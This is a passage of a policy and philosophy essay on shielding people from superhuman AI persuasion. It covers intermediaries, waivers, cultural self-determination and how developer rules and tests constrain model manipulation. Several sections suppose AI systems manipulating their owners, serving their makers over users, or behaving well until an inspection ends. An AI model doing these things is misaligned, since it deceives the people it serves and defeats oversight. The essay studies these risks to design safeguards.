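An intermediary much less capable than the sender may miss the manipulation, while an equally capable one could manipulate its owner. It would be well placed to do so because it reads and rewrites all her messages and has her trust. Bostrom and Shulman say that making such a capable AI honest may require solving the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems the aims that people intend. Even if the AI were honest, people would struggle to verify it.

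A weak intermediary could still be useful, because checking a claim is often easier than inventing a persuasive one. A simple program can look up the price of wheat. It can also enforce rules that don't require understanding the message, such as a limit on length or a three-day delay on requests for money. In the British experiments, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to match their length and pace, which suggests that such crude limits can matter.

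The owner of a strong intermediary could confine it to choosing from a few fixed labels, so that it could not write anything persuasive of its own. The owner could also keep the original message available. The intermediary would still have some influence through its choice of labels.

The farmer could also use two intermediaries from rival makers. If each independently missed 5% of manipulative messages, both would miss only one in 400. But if she took every flag from either one seriously, the share of honest messages flagged would almost double, from 5% to 9.75%. Their mistakes would probably overlap if their makers had trained them on similar material.

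The farmer still has to trust a powerful mind, but she can choose one that has a single job and no interest in her land. If she can't judge its honesty herself, she might rely on what Bostrom and Shulman call trust-chains. Each person trusts some authority that can verify one of the AI systems, and people can accept an answer when the verified systems agree.

### Who gains the influence

A company that supplied intermediaries to most people in a country would have great power over what they read and believed. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns similarly about "platform agents", AI assistants that stand between people and the digital world but serve the companies that control them. It proposes "agent advocates" instead, which would act only in their users' interests, defend them against surveillance and help them coordinate with each other. The widower's assistant behaves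 like a platform agent, whereas an advocate would tell him why the requests for money always come on Sunday evenings.

Users would need a way to tell an advocate from a platform agent that claims to be one. Forethought suggests "flip tests", in which testers change only the name of the organisation or ideology in a case and check whether the AI's answer changes. This would at least expose a crude bias. Suppose testers give an intermediary 1,000 adverts under its maker's name and the same 1,000 under a rival's. If it flags 30 of the first set and 60 of the second, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a thousand.

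Outsiders can capture an intermediary too. A commenter on the LessWrong proposal predicted that once people knew a guardian learned from users' reports, they would organise to report their opponents' posts as clickbait. A supporter answered that people could form groups with their own rules, and belong to several at once, instead of all sharing one standard. That would prevent any single builder or faction from controlling every filter, but it would also make it easier for groups to shut out their critics.

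### Filters against the truth

In the same Forethought article, Finnveden describes how this could lead to lock-in. He thinks people will probably rely on personal AI assistants to choose what they read, which could be crucial for defending them against persuasion. But some people may ask their assistants to block attempts to persuade them of views they find reprehensible. Some of those views may be correct, and these people might then never be able to change their minds. Communities could also press their members to use such filters, even if the official purpose was something else. A church might recommend a filter against indecency that also removes letters from former members, and a sealed community could make using such a filter a condition of membership.

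People have always been free to avoid books they expect to dislike. A slaveholder in 1800 could refuse to read abolitionist pamphlets, but he might still hear a sermon against slavery or an awkward question from a nephew. An intermediary that screened everything he read and heard could prevent these chance encounters, and he would never learn what he had missed.

As a safeguard, people could agree on how intermediaries should judge arguments before anyone knows which conclusions the rules will favour. Bostrom and Shulman suggest this for AI judgements in general, as does Forethought. In the town's dispute over the dam, the two sides could settle the rules before any intermediary had read a letter, while each still expected a fair procedure to favour it. If they waited until the results were in, the losing side would have a reason to call the procedure unreliable.

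The rules could also allow intermediaries to filter methods of persuasion but not conclusions. An intermediary could remove false claims, flattery and invented deadlines, but it would have to deliver a short, plain summary of every serious argument. Its owner could throw the summary away unread. Under this rule, a slaveholder's intermediary would have had to pass on the case against slavery. But plain summaries leave out much of what changes people's values. Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned many readers against slavery by making them care about invented characters, and a list of its checkable claims would have moved hardly anyone. People would therefore need access to the original, even though a superhuman mind could also use a novel to manipulate them.

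## Should people be allowed to give up the protections?

Suppose a fiddler on the island wants to study with the digital composers. Her intermediary can check the facts in their letters, but a plain summary of a piece of music is no use to her. She asks to deal with them directly, for as long and as often as she likes. The islanders have to decide whether to allow such a waiver, in which she voluntarily gives up a protection.

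### The case for letting her

The simplest argument for letting someone give up the protections is that the mind at risk is her own. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) argues that a competent adult has the final say over her life, even when she chooses badly, because it belongs to her. If others stopped her whenever she was about to make a mistake, she would not be governing herself.

Feinberg allows the law to step in only when a choice is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, a view philosophers call soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains it with a variation on an example from Mill, in which a man who speaks only Japanese is about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go. Similarly,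 the islanders could delay the fiddler until they were sure she understood the risks, but could not refuse her after that.

She can also argue that she would gain from direct contact, because some benefits, such as friendship or years of lessons with a great teacher, are mostly lost when an intermediary is involved. The other islanders might gain too. If no human ever dealt with the composers directly, the islanders would know what such contact is like only from what the composers and the intermediaries told them.

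### Selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, and he defends the rule that such a contract is void. He reasons that society normally leaves people's choices alone because choosing something is evidence that the chooser finds it desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choices, so his staying with his master is no evidence that he wants to stay. Gerald Dworkin turned this argument into a general principle. As the philosopher Andrew Sneddon explains, Dworkin refuses such contracts in order to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices.

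Not everyone accepts this. *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) treats the right not to be enslaved as one that people can waive, like other rights. Alexander (2010), in *Voluntary Enslavement*, argues that courts should reconsider their refusal to enforce long-term contracts for personal service. The usual objection is that people may regret these contracts, but he points out that every contract carries that risk. He is right that regret alone proves little, but the greater danger for the fiddler may be that contact leaves her unable to regret anything.

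Feinberg distinguishes waiving a right from renouncing it for good. A landowner who invites a stranger in waives his right to keep people off his land, but he can tell the stranger to leave at any time. A stronger waiver lasts for a fixed time. Feinberg imagines a man who locks himself in a room and throws away the key. His only visitors bring food at nine each morning, so if he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait 23 hours to get out. Someone who agrees to become a slave renounces his freedom permanently.

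The islanders could recognise the first two kinds of waiver but not the third. They would only need to require the composers to stop when the fiddler told them to, even if she had signed a permanent waiver, and would not have to punish her for signing it.

This solution does not fully address Bostrom and Shulman's warning about new motives that protect themselves. The fiddler might be free to end her lessons on any day and never want to. Her waiver would then be permanent in practice, even though she could legally revoke it. The law could forbid the most direct way of keeping her from wanting to stop, such as an implant that made her loyal to the composers. But years of conversation might have the same effect without any single act that an official could prohibit.

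### When the influence produces the consent

The fiddler wants to study with the composers because she overheard their music. Every wish has causes, and a girl who takes up medicine because she admires her doctor still has the right to choose. But if the composers played their music to attract pupils, they helped cause the fiddler's request. Whichever definition of manipulation the law adopts, a waiver is more worrying when whoever gains from it has worked to bring it about.

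An examiner could test whether the fiddler's choice was voluntary. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists what Feinberg thinks makes a choice less voluntary: coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning and carelessness. The standard for voluntariness rises with the size of the possible harm and how hard it would be to undo, so a lifelong waiver would have to meet a higher standard than a week's trial.

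A superhuman mind could help her meet even the highest standard for a voluntary choice. Having foreseen that she would end up agreeing, it could correct her factual mistakes, wait until she was calm and patiently take her through the reasons on both sides. The examiner would then find her choice almost perfectly voluntary.

Arneson has other reasons to doubt that voluntariness matters so much. Someone can choose freely and carefully every time and still ruin her life. He thinks the law may sometimes override even a fully voluntary choice, if the harm is great enough and the restriction slight enough. On that view, it would be easier to justify making the fiddler wait six months, which restricts her only slightly, than banning her from the lessons for life.

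Mill considered restricting the persuader instead. He asked whether a society that lets people gamble must also let someone run a gambling house for a living. He saw considerable force in the argument that the state may keep away persuaders who profit from the choice, but he did not decide the question. A law on waivers could likewise forbid superhuman minds and their owners from asking people for a waiver or offering anything in return for one.

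Mill also thought the law could require sellers of poisons to record each buyer's name and purpose, and sometimes to have a witness present. A registrar could similarly record who first suggested the fiddler's waiver and what she hoped to get from it. She could later compare those hopes with what she wants at that point, though the record would not prove that her wish for the waiver was her own.

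Pressure to waive the protections can also come from other humans. Bostrom and Shulman fear spirals in which factions demand ever more extreme loyalty, but ordinary competition could also create this pressure. Suppose a bank finds that clerks who consult a digital mind directly work twice as fast. If the bank and its competitors hire only clerks who have waived their protections, clerks who want to keep them will have to change careers. A ban on asking job applicants about waivers would help only a little, because the bank could still see who worked faster.

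### The person who comes back

After three years of lessons, the fiddler finds the old tunes dull and asks to renew her waiver. She would never have signed the first one if she had foreseen this. The islanders now have to decide whether to follow her earlier judgment or her present one.

Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he does ask for her consent, and she may reasonably feel that he cannot release her from her promise because he is no longer the man she made it to.

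Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, gives authority to the person choosing now. If young people knowingly take up smoking for the sake of style, their regret at sixty does not make the choice any less voluntary. This view supports letting the fiddler sign the first waiver, and it equally supports letting her sign another later, even if the composers have by then shaped everything she wants.

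She may have learned to hear things in music that nobody else on the island can, so the change in her taste does not show that anything went wrong. It would be a better sign of trouble if she could no longer explain why she once loved the old tunes, or if she took any suggestion of a break from the composers as an insult. An examiner could look for both signs, although a mind that knew the examiner's questions could prepare her for them.

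### Bringing ideas home

The fiddler will also play for her neighbours and talk to them, and they have not given up their protections. Mill's argument for leaving people alone is strongest when a choice affects only the person making it, but her choice may affect the whole island.

A simple model borrowed from epidemiology shows how much this could matter. Suppose each person who takes up an idea tries to spread it for a while and then stops, convincing 1.5 others on average if nobody resists. If a share *r* of the people they talk to are resistant, each convinces only 1.5 × (1 − *r*) others on average. The idea dies out if that number is below 1, which happens when *r* is more than a third. The table shows the typical result in a town of 10,000 where ten people bring the idea home and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

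| Share of people resistant | New converts per convert at first | Total convinced, including the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | about 5,800 |
| 20% | 1.2 | about 2,600 |
| 40% | 0.9 | about 95 |
| 60% | 0.6 | about 25 |

A moderate change in resistance therefore makes the difference between an idea that a few dozen people hold and one that takes over a quarter of the town. Waivers could cause such a change. Suppose 40% of people are resistant while everyone keeps the protections, and that anyone who signs a waiver loses their resistance. Once more than a sixth of the town had signed, resistance would fall below a third, since 0.4 × 5/6 = 1/3. The first hundred waivers might do little harm, but the two-thousandth might matter a great deal. The protections may contribute less to resistance than this example assumes, though, because an intermediary that checks only messages from machines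 does not make anyone resistant to an idea they hear from a cousin.

The figure of 1.5 is invented, and nobody has measured it for ideas that come from digital minds. The model also leaves out much of how people really change their minds:

- People talk mostly to others like themselves, so an idea could sweep through the island's musicians even if the island as a whole was resistant.
- Many people give up a new idea only to take it up again later, and opponents can win converts back.
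- Some customs spread only when a person sees several friends adopt them, which makes it harder for a few people to start a change.
- A superhuman mind could design a story for retelling. If each convert would then convince three others, two-thirds of the people they talked to would have to be resistant.

The model also makes no distinction between good ideas and bad ones. Knowledge of how to prevent cholera might spread in the same way, and a town with 60% resistance would be slow to learn it. The fiddler affects her neighbours, but so does every traveller who comes home with new opinions. The spread of ideas is a reason to monitor how many people have signed waivers, and perhaps to limit the number at any one time, but it is a much weaker reason to stop one woman from taking lessons. Whether a community may limit its members for the sake of its culture is a separate question.

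### Comparing the safeguards

The fiddler could give her consent before she has any contact with superhuman minds. Nobody could then say that those minds had produced her consent, but she would also know least about what she was agreeing to. In a society where digital minds teach in schools and run clinics, hardly anyone would be able to consent before such contact.

A waiting period is easier to arrange, and there is some evidence that short ones work against impulses. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) found that American laws delaying handgun purchases by a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%. But a wish that a patient mind had cultivated for years would probably outlast a few days. Even the effect of a single conversation with today's chatbots fades slowly. About 40% of it remained after one month in the larger British study, and about a seventh remained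 after ten months in the later contest with debating champions. That suggests a wait of many months, with no contact with the superhuman mind in the meantime.

With staged exposure, the fiddler might have one lesson, then a month without any, then a week of lessons and another break. She would know more at each stage, and a friend could tell her if she seemed different. At each decision, she should be compared with how she was when she first applied, because a series of small changes could otherwise go unnoticed. The breaks would also show whether she could still do without the composers.

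Automatic expiry has a precedent in *On Liberty*, where Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal relations or services should bind people only for a limited time. Mill added that ending such an agreement can still wrong someone who has built a life around it, as the widower could be wronged if his digital companion had to leave every two years. A changed person can still renew after expiry, so its value depends on a gap before renewal in which she hears from people other than the composers.

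Some gamblers make the opposite choice, giving up a freedom to gain protection. In many countries, they can ask casinos to refuse them entry. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2000) questioned people at a Quebec casino who had previously excluded themselves. About 30% said they had stopped gambling during the ban, but 36% had gone back to the casino, which relied on staff to recognise them. Because these people had all chosen to exclude themselves, the figures do not show how much of the improvement the ban caused.

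GAMSTOP, a British scheme, lets people block themselves from online gambling sites for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot cancel early. When the period ends, the block stays until they ask to have it removed, and they must then wait another day. Waivers could work similarly, letting people return to the protections quickly but making them wait to leave.

The fiddler could also write down beforehand what she would want if she changed. Some people with serious mental illness write psychiatric advance directives, which state how they want to be treated in a future crisis. Some ask doctors to ignore their later refusals. Trials of such plans have had mixed results. In an English trial with 569 people, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) found that crisis plans made jointly with clinicians did not significantly reduce compulsory admissions to hospital. In a French trial with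 394 people, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) gave one group help from a trained fellow patient in writing a directive. Within a year, 27% of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the others. The help people get in writing such a statement may matter a good deal.

The comparison with the fiddler is imperfect because a person who recovers from mania can usually say which of her wishes came from the illness, while nobody has a similar outside standard for judging the fiddler's wishes. If the fiddler's written statement automatically overruled her, she could not act on anything she had learned since writing it.

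A panel of people she chose in advance could weigh the statement against her present wishes. Members who had never dealt with the composers might mistake her new understanding for corruption, while members who had might share whatever was wrong with her. A panel with both kinds of members would be better, with the power to pause her lessons but not to end them permanently.

The islanders would do best to combine several of these safeguards for adults. They could let an adult waive protections for a stated purpose, after a wait and a trial. The holder could cancel the waiver at once, and it would lapse after a year or two. The islanders should refuse permanent waivers and any treatment designed to stop a person from changing her mind.

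### Children

Mill excluded children from his rule that people may run risks with their own lives, and few people would let a seven-year-old give up these protections. A fixed age would be simple to apply but would treat a thoughtful fifteen-year-old the same as a seven-year-old. English medical law is more flexible, because the House of Lords held in the *Gillick* case of 1985 that children under sixteen can consent to treatment if they understand it well enough. That test would work less well here, because a superhuman mind could easily teach a child to give the right answers without understanding them.

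Parents should not be able to waive a child's protections either, except for a particular need such as urgent medical care. A parent who waives only her own protections is a harder case. If the fiddler's teacher speaks aloud in her kitchen every evening, her son will grow up hearing it too, just as if his own protections had been waived. Her waiver could require her to take her lessons out of his hearing, but she could still tell him about them.

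## Who decides how a human culture's values may change after contact?

When the fiddler brings the composers' ideas home, her neighbours could ask the composers to stop playing at noon, or ask her to stop repeating what she has learned. Both requests assume that a people may steer changes in its own culture. Philosophers have defended that claim for human nations but disagree about its limits.

### The claim to decide

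*National Self-Determination* (Margalit and Raz, 1990) bases the claim on what it calls encompassing groups. The culture of such a group covers much of life, including cooking, marriage and careers, and shapes the tastes and opportunities of people who grow up in it. Members recognise one another, see membership as a large part of who they are, and don't have to achieve anything to belong. Nations usually meet these conditions, unlike the supporters of a football club.

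Margalit and Raz argue that a group matters because of what it does for its members. If its culture decays, they have fewer worthwhile things to do and be. Members are usually the best judges of whether their group needs political independence to prosper, so they should have the right to decide, and their choice stands even if it is a mistake. But Margalit and Raz require that an overwhelming majority want independence, because the step is hard to reverse. The group must also be trying to protect its prosperity and self-respect, rather than, for example, its control of a uranium mine. It must be likely to respect the basic rights of everyone living in the territory, and it must limit serious harm to other countries.

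Margalit and Raz also require that the group form a substantial majority in its territory, which could rule out humans altogether. If 5,000 islanders shared their island with 50,000 digital minds, and the law counted those minds as inhabitants, others should still consider the islanders' interests, but the islanders would have no right to decide. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to vastly outnumber people, so every human community could end up in that position.

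The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a better model here, because the peoples it protects are mostly minorities. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, and the four opponents, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, all later endorsed it. Article 3 gives indigenous peoples a right to self-determination, which includes freely pursuing their cultural development. Article 8 protects them from forced assimilation and calls on states to prevent any action with the "aim or effect" of depriving them of their cultural values. The word "effect" matters for the islanders because the composers never aimed to displace the old tunes.

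Article 19 requires states to consult indigenous peoples, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" to laws and administrative measures that may affect them. Lawyers dispute whether this amounts to a veto. On the island, officials could easily check whether anyone asked for consent before the composers moved in, but establishing whether that consent was free and informed would be as hard as it is for the fiddler's waiver. Article 19 applies only to governments, so it wouldn't cover a company's digital assistant, and the declaration is not a binding treaty.

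### Protecting members and restricting them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of claims a minority may make in the name of its culture. External protections limit what outsiders with more economic or political power may do to the group, while internal restrictions limit what its own members may do. Kymlicka defends external protections and rejects internal restrictions. On this view, the island may limit the composers' playing hours but may not forbid the fiddler to study with them.

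The distinction is hard to apply to speech. A rule that forbids a digital mind to write to the islanders also keeps its letters from islanders who want them. A ban on unsolicited contact comes closer to pure protection, since anyone who wants a letter can ask for one, but it wouldn't stop the music.

Feminist critics have made a similar point about group rights in general. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, sees a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultures. For example, self-government may allow a Native community's leaders to exclude the children of women who marry outsiders. Leaders also have a reason to exaggerate their group's unity, because a united group has a stronger case for special treatment.

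Suppose only sons inherit boats on the island. A girl asks a digital mind how other societies handle inheritance, gets an honest answer and begins to object to the custom. The elders could truthfully say that contact is changing the island's values and invoke the island's right to stop it. But the girl has only learned that inheritance could work differently. A right to steer cultural change therefore needs a rule about who speaks for the culture. Some feminist philosophers want to give special weight to the women whom a disputed custom affects.

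The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that the state should not interfere with groups as long as their members are free to leave. He accepts that this means tolerating communities that raise children unschooled and illiterate. But the right to leave is little use to someone who doesn't know of anywhere else to go.

Jeremy Waldron questions whether there is a distinct culture to protect. Trade, empire and migration have mixed cultures for centuries, and he thinks people need cultural materials, which can come from anywhere, more than they need one particular culture. American culture, for instance, draws on the Bible, Roman myths and the Grimms' fairy tales. Trying to preserve a culture may favour one supposedly pure version of it and make it less able to adapt.

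Kymlicka replies that borrowed things become meaningful once they enter a shared language and way of life. He says his protections are meant to let a minority continue its practices for as long as it wishes, without freezing them. Waldron seems right that the island has no pure music to preserve. Still, islanders made the old mixtures themselves, from many sources. If one source supplies most of the new songs, stories and jokes, and these are better than any islander can make, islanders may have little mixing left to do.

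### Letting AIs do the competing

Competition may change a culture even if nobody sets out to change it. The island's fishermen may have to adopt the habits of whoever sells the most fish. In a 2021 essay, Paul Christiano proposed to "decouple" deliberation from competition. By deliberation he meant working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. It rewards people for adopting whatever ideas spread or win, even ideas they would not endorse on reflection.

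One solution would be to pause competition until people had finished thinking. Christiano thought this would be very difficult, because it would mean stopping wars and any economic growth that might give someone an advantage later. Under his alternative, AI systems that reliably do what their owners intend would earn money, defend their owners and gather influence for them. Meanwhile, the owners could think at a human pace and, once they knew what they wanted, tell the AIs how to use that influence.

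He expected persuasion to undermine the separation, because people deliberate by talking to each other, and talking also lets them mislead each other. Two groups could deliberate apart, possibly for a very long time, but when they met again each would have to wonder whether the other had turned hostile. They could also agree not to manipulate each other or race to become smarter, preferably before either knew which would end up stronger.

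Christiano also worried that decoupling would remove a check on bad reasoning. A community that habitually reasons badly normally loses ground to communities that see the world more accurately. If its AI protects its share of resources whatever its members believe, the only remedy is to wait for them to start reasoning better.

### Does competition keep people honest?

Wei Dai took this worry further, suggesting that hardly anyone may know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. In his account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to raise their living standards. Beliefs also work partly as social signals, like clothes, so standards of reasoning may drift the way fashions do. In the past, groups that came upon good standards by chance gained influence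 over the rest. He saw nothing that would reverse a bad drift if this competition ended.

Christiano replied that he and Dai differed in degree. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently, and noted that many stories of decline depend on violence and insecure property, which would make them a poor guide to a safe and prosperous world. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but said he was watching severe decline at the time. People he knew had become certain of false claims about the 2020 American election, and he could not talk them out of it.

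They also guessed, without data, how much of the future's potential value humanity would lose through bad deliberation. Dai thought the figure could easily exceed 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his figures, removing competition altogether would lose roughly 5% of the future's value, and the benefits of decoupling might well outweigh that loss. If Dai is right about both the size of the losses and their remedy, decoupling could be a disaster.

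Dai's history is at least partly right, since Meiji Japan reformed itself under foreign threat. But competition tests whether a belief helps its holders win, which makes it a decent test of beliefs about ships and medicine but a poor test of beliefs about how to treat the old or the conquered. The power that spread European science was also used to build the residential schools. A community protected from competition would therefore lose less by sheltering its values than by sheltering its factual beliefs, which would need some other check, such as comparing its forecasts with those of its neighbours.

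Christiano suggested keeping some safer forms of competition, with states competing to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. That would put pressure on a badly run island as long as its people could see how others lived and were free to move.

### Homeschooling until the year 3000

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a community without that pressure in a 2025 essay about Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000. In his scenario, people share wealth widely enough that nobody has to work, AIs don't seize power, and no person becomes a dictator. Governments don't force AIs to expose people to other views, but they also don't give people complete freedom to shut those views out.

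Life outside a closed community would then become more dangerous. AIs would produce media that hold people's attention better than anything today, and movements could use AI to test new slogans far faster than people can. Cheap AI labour would make it worthwhile to manipulate anyone, not just the very rich. A stranger who flirts with you might be following a plan that an AI had spent the equivalent of years preparing. Parents would have good reason to shield their children from this.

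Advanced AI also makes it easier for a community to isolate itself. At present, parents who distrust mainstream culture have to vet books and websites themselves, and their children may miss out on qualifications and jobs. An AI could write ten thousand novels that reflect the parents' values and are as gripping as any bestseller. It could teach calculus very well, leave evolution out of the curriculum, and read every message a child receives. If nobody needs a job, isolation no longer harms the children's economic prospects. If medicine also ends ageing, the elders who wrote the community's rules may still be enforcing them a thousand years later.

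In Shlegeris's example, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI answers that only members who use AI to defend their faith will keep it. He asks for advice, which some of the congregation follow for centuries.

Shlegeris's friends tend to reply that people who reflected carefully would want their beliefs to respond to evidence. He thinks this is truer of his friends than of most people. People who must choose between a belief central to their identity and the principle of believing what a wiser version of themselves would believe will usually keep the belief. If an AI tells them that their faith is unfounded, they can switch to an AI that disagrees.

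He isn't confident in this forecast, and a story about one congregation can't show how common such communities would be. But the scenario doesn't require anyone to break a law or act foolishly. Any filter good enough to protect people from superhuman persuasion could also block ordinary factual material, such as a geology textbook.

### How the Amish review a telephone

The Amish have made collective choices about technology for over a century. Each church district, usually of 20 to 40 families, has its own mostly unwritten rules, which the baptised members confirm they accept twice a year, before communion. Women take part in these decisions, although only men can be ministers. Often somebody tries a new device, the neighbours watch how it affects family and church life, and the district then allows, limits or forbids it.

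Around 1910, Amish leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from the home after some families had installed them. They later accepted shared telephones in small sheds away from the house. This arrangement keeps much of the telephone's benefit, such as letting a farmer call the vet, while avoiding much of its influence, since calls can't interrupt his dinner.

Because districts decide separately, each can also learn from its neighbours' experience. Each fellowship of the Old Order Mennonites of Ontario, a related people, likewise sets its own rules on technology, according to School of the Unconformed's *The Sacred Triad*.

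The Amish population has grown under the arrangement. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that it rose from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, which is more than 3% a year. Few outsiders join, so nearly all the growth comes from large families. About 85% of the children join the church as adults. This doesn't prove that they are content, because schooling normally ends after the eighth grade and many churches shun baptised members who leave, which makes leaving harder.

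Shlegeris's scenario depends heavily on how many people leave. Suppose each generation of a closed community has just enough children to replace itself, and 15% of each generation leaves. After forty generations, or about a thousand years, the community would have shrunk to about one-670th of its original size. If AI tutors and filters cut departures to 1%, two-thirds of it would remain. The Amish live among non-Amish neighbours, sell them furniture and can see how they live, whereas a community with perfect filters might prevent its children from seeing how outsiders live.

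The Amish method would work less well on a superhuman mind than on a telephone, because the mind could behave well until the trial ended, and most of the evidence about its effects would come from the family that tried it. The Amish also rely on the surrounding society for hospitals and defence.

### Telling drift from progress

A community that wants to steer change needs some idea of which changes to resist. Suppose that before contact, the islanders let teachers beat pupils and expected every adult to visit an elderly neighbour once a week. Forty years later they have dropped both customs, and most of them approve of both changes. Many outsiders would call the end of the beatings progress and the end of the visits a loss, but they would be judging by their own values. An islander might answer that women had made nearly all the visits and were glad to stop.

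One test is whether the islanders of forty years ago would have accepted the reasons for the change. They may already have believed that the strong should not hurt the weak, but not applied this belief to schoolrooms. Many reforms that people now admire would pass this test. But a really new moral insight would fail it, and a superhuman mind could probably find a series of plausible steps from the islanders' old beliefs to almost any conclusion.

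Dai fears that people will ask their AIs to protect them from value drift when neither they nor the AIs can distinguish drift from philosophical progress. He wants researchers to work out what makes philosophical reasoning good, a subject he calls metaphilosophy. He would pause AI development while they did this, presumably for decades. AIs could then point out errors in moral arguments much as they point out errors in proofs. In a discussion of Shlegeris's essay, another participant doubted that people would agree on a theory of good philosophical reasoning, because many would judge it by whether it contradicted beliefs they already held. Dai answered that it might take much further work to show that the theory contradicted those beliefs, and that people might have accepted it by then. He also granted that there may be no good theory.

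Without one, a community can't be sure that it is blocking only bad changes. It can still try to keep its mistakes reversible, which depends largely on how it makes decisions.

### Votes, assemblies, expiry dates and visitors

In a simple vote, 51% of the islanders could seal the island or open it completely. A two-thirds rule would prevent that, but it favours whatever is already in place. If 900 people vote and repealing a restriction takes two-thirds of them, 301 can keep it in force. Margalit and Raz's reason for wanting an overwhelming majority suggests a better rule. A simple majority could decide anything that the next vote can undo, such as the composers' playing hours. Steps that are hard to reverse would need far more support, whether they open every school to digital tutors or seal the harbour.

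A citizens' assembly of ordinary people, picked largely at random, can study a question for longer than most voters will. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens and a chairwoman spent five weekends on the country's abortion law. Most favoured liberalising it, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. A superhuman mind would have only 99 people to win over in such an assembly, but a small group is also easier to shelter. The island could run two assemblies, one that hears from the composers and one that hears only from humans. If they reached different conclusions, the islanders would not know which was right, but they could take a closer look at the composers' arguments.

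A sunset clause makes a rule lapse after a fixed time unless people renew it. Such clauses fit Christiano's view that society might restrict some binding commitments that AI would make possible. He thinks the ability to lock in a bad view is the main cause of the easy failures. But if a ban on contact lapsed, the island could be open to everything the next morning, which might be harder to undo than the ban. Permissions should therefore expire too, and whatever is in place should be extended briefly while people decide. Renewal would also mean little if nobody died. If 1,000 elders wrote the rules and 200 people have grown up since, the young cannot outvote them. The island could require a separate majority among those who have come of age since the last vote.

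These procedures would do little for Shlegeris's homeschoolers, who could hold a fair vote every twenty years and renew the rules each time without ever having heard a good argument against them. They would need a guaranteed right to hear outside views, which neither parents nor elders could waive for them. A superhuman mind might use this right to reach the community, so the law could limit it to human visitors, ideally including people who had left the community, and to books from before contact.

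Somebody outside the community would have to enforce this right and decide which visitors and books it covers. Elders who had kept digital minds out for a century might reasonably ask whether digital minds had advised the official who drew up the list.

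## Could the rules be enforced against minds more capable than the enforcers?

An official who polices a superhuman mind may be unable to follow its reasoning, whereas one who decides which books may enter a closed community can at least read them. The official also has to assume that the mind foresaw the inspection. Even so, developers could build restraint into the minds, courts could punish the companies that run them, digital enforcers could inspect them, and rival minds could expose one another's violations.

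### Rules that developers write for their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, the company asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions by selective emphasis. It should also be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society. Anthropic adds, as a rough test, that Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out.

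By that test, the mind that compared forty thousand wordings to remind the farmer of her father at the right moment should probably have stopped, even though everything it said was true. But Claude has to apply the test to itself. Manipulation is not among the document's seven hard constraints, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons, which no instruction or argument may override. Anthropic does want honesty to work almost like one of them.

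OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by leaving out relevant facts. It mostly allows persuasion on request, so if a user says that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, the model should make a real attempt. A company that builds a product on the model may also have it argue one side of a political question, and users may not know that it has. A land buyer's model could therefore push the buyer's agenda without having one of its own. OpenAI separately rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, so the farmer's protection would depend on where a sales pitch becomes manipulation.

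A developer can rewrite such rules at any time. OpenAI revised its own two months later, adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). The developer also has to train the model to follow the rules. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar complains that Anthropic gives little detail on how it uses the constitution in training. He also thinks Anthropic avoids hard questions in the document, such as what Claude should do if loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with keeping the public's trust.

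### What tests of the models find

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, but even a mind that kept the rules in 99.99% of its conversations would break them in a thousand conversations a day if it held ten million.

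Developers also differ in how much persuasion their models refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused to argue for extreme causes, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, even without special tricks. Someone who wants a persuader will choose a model that complies, so refusals by some models don't protect people from the others.

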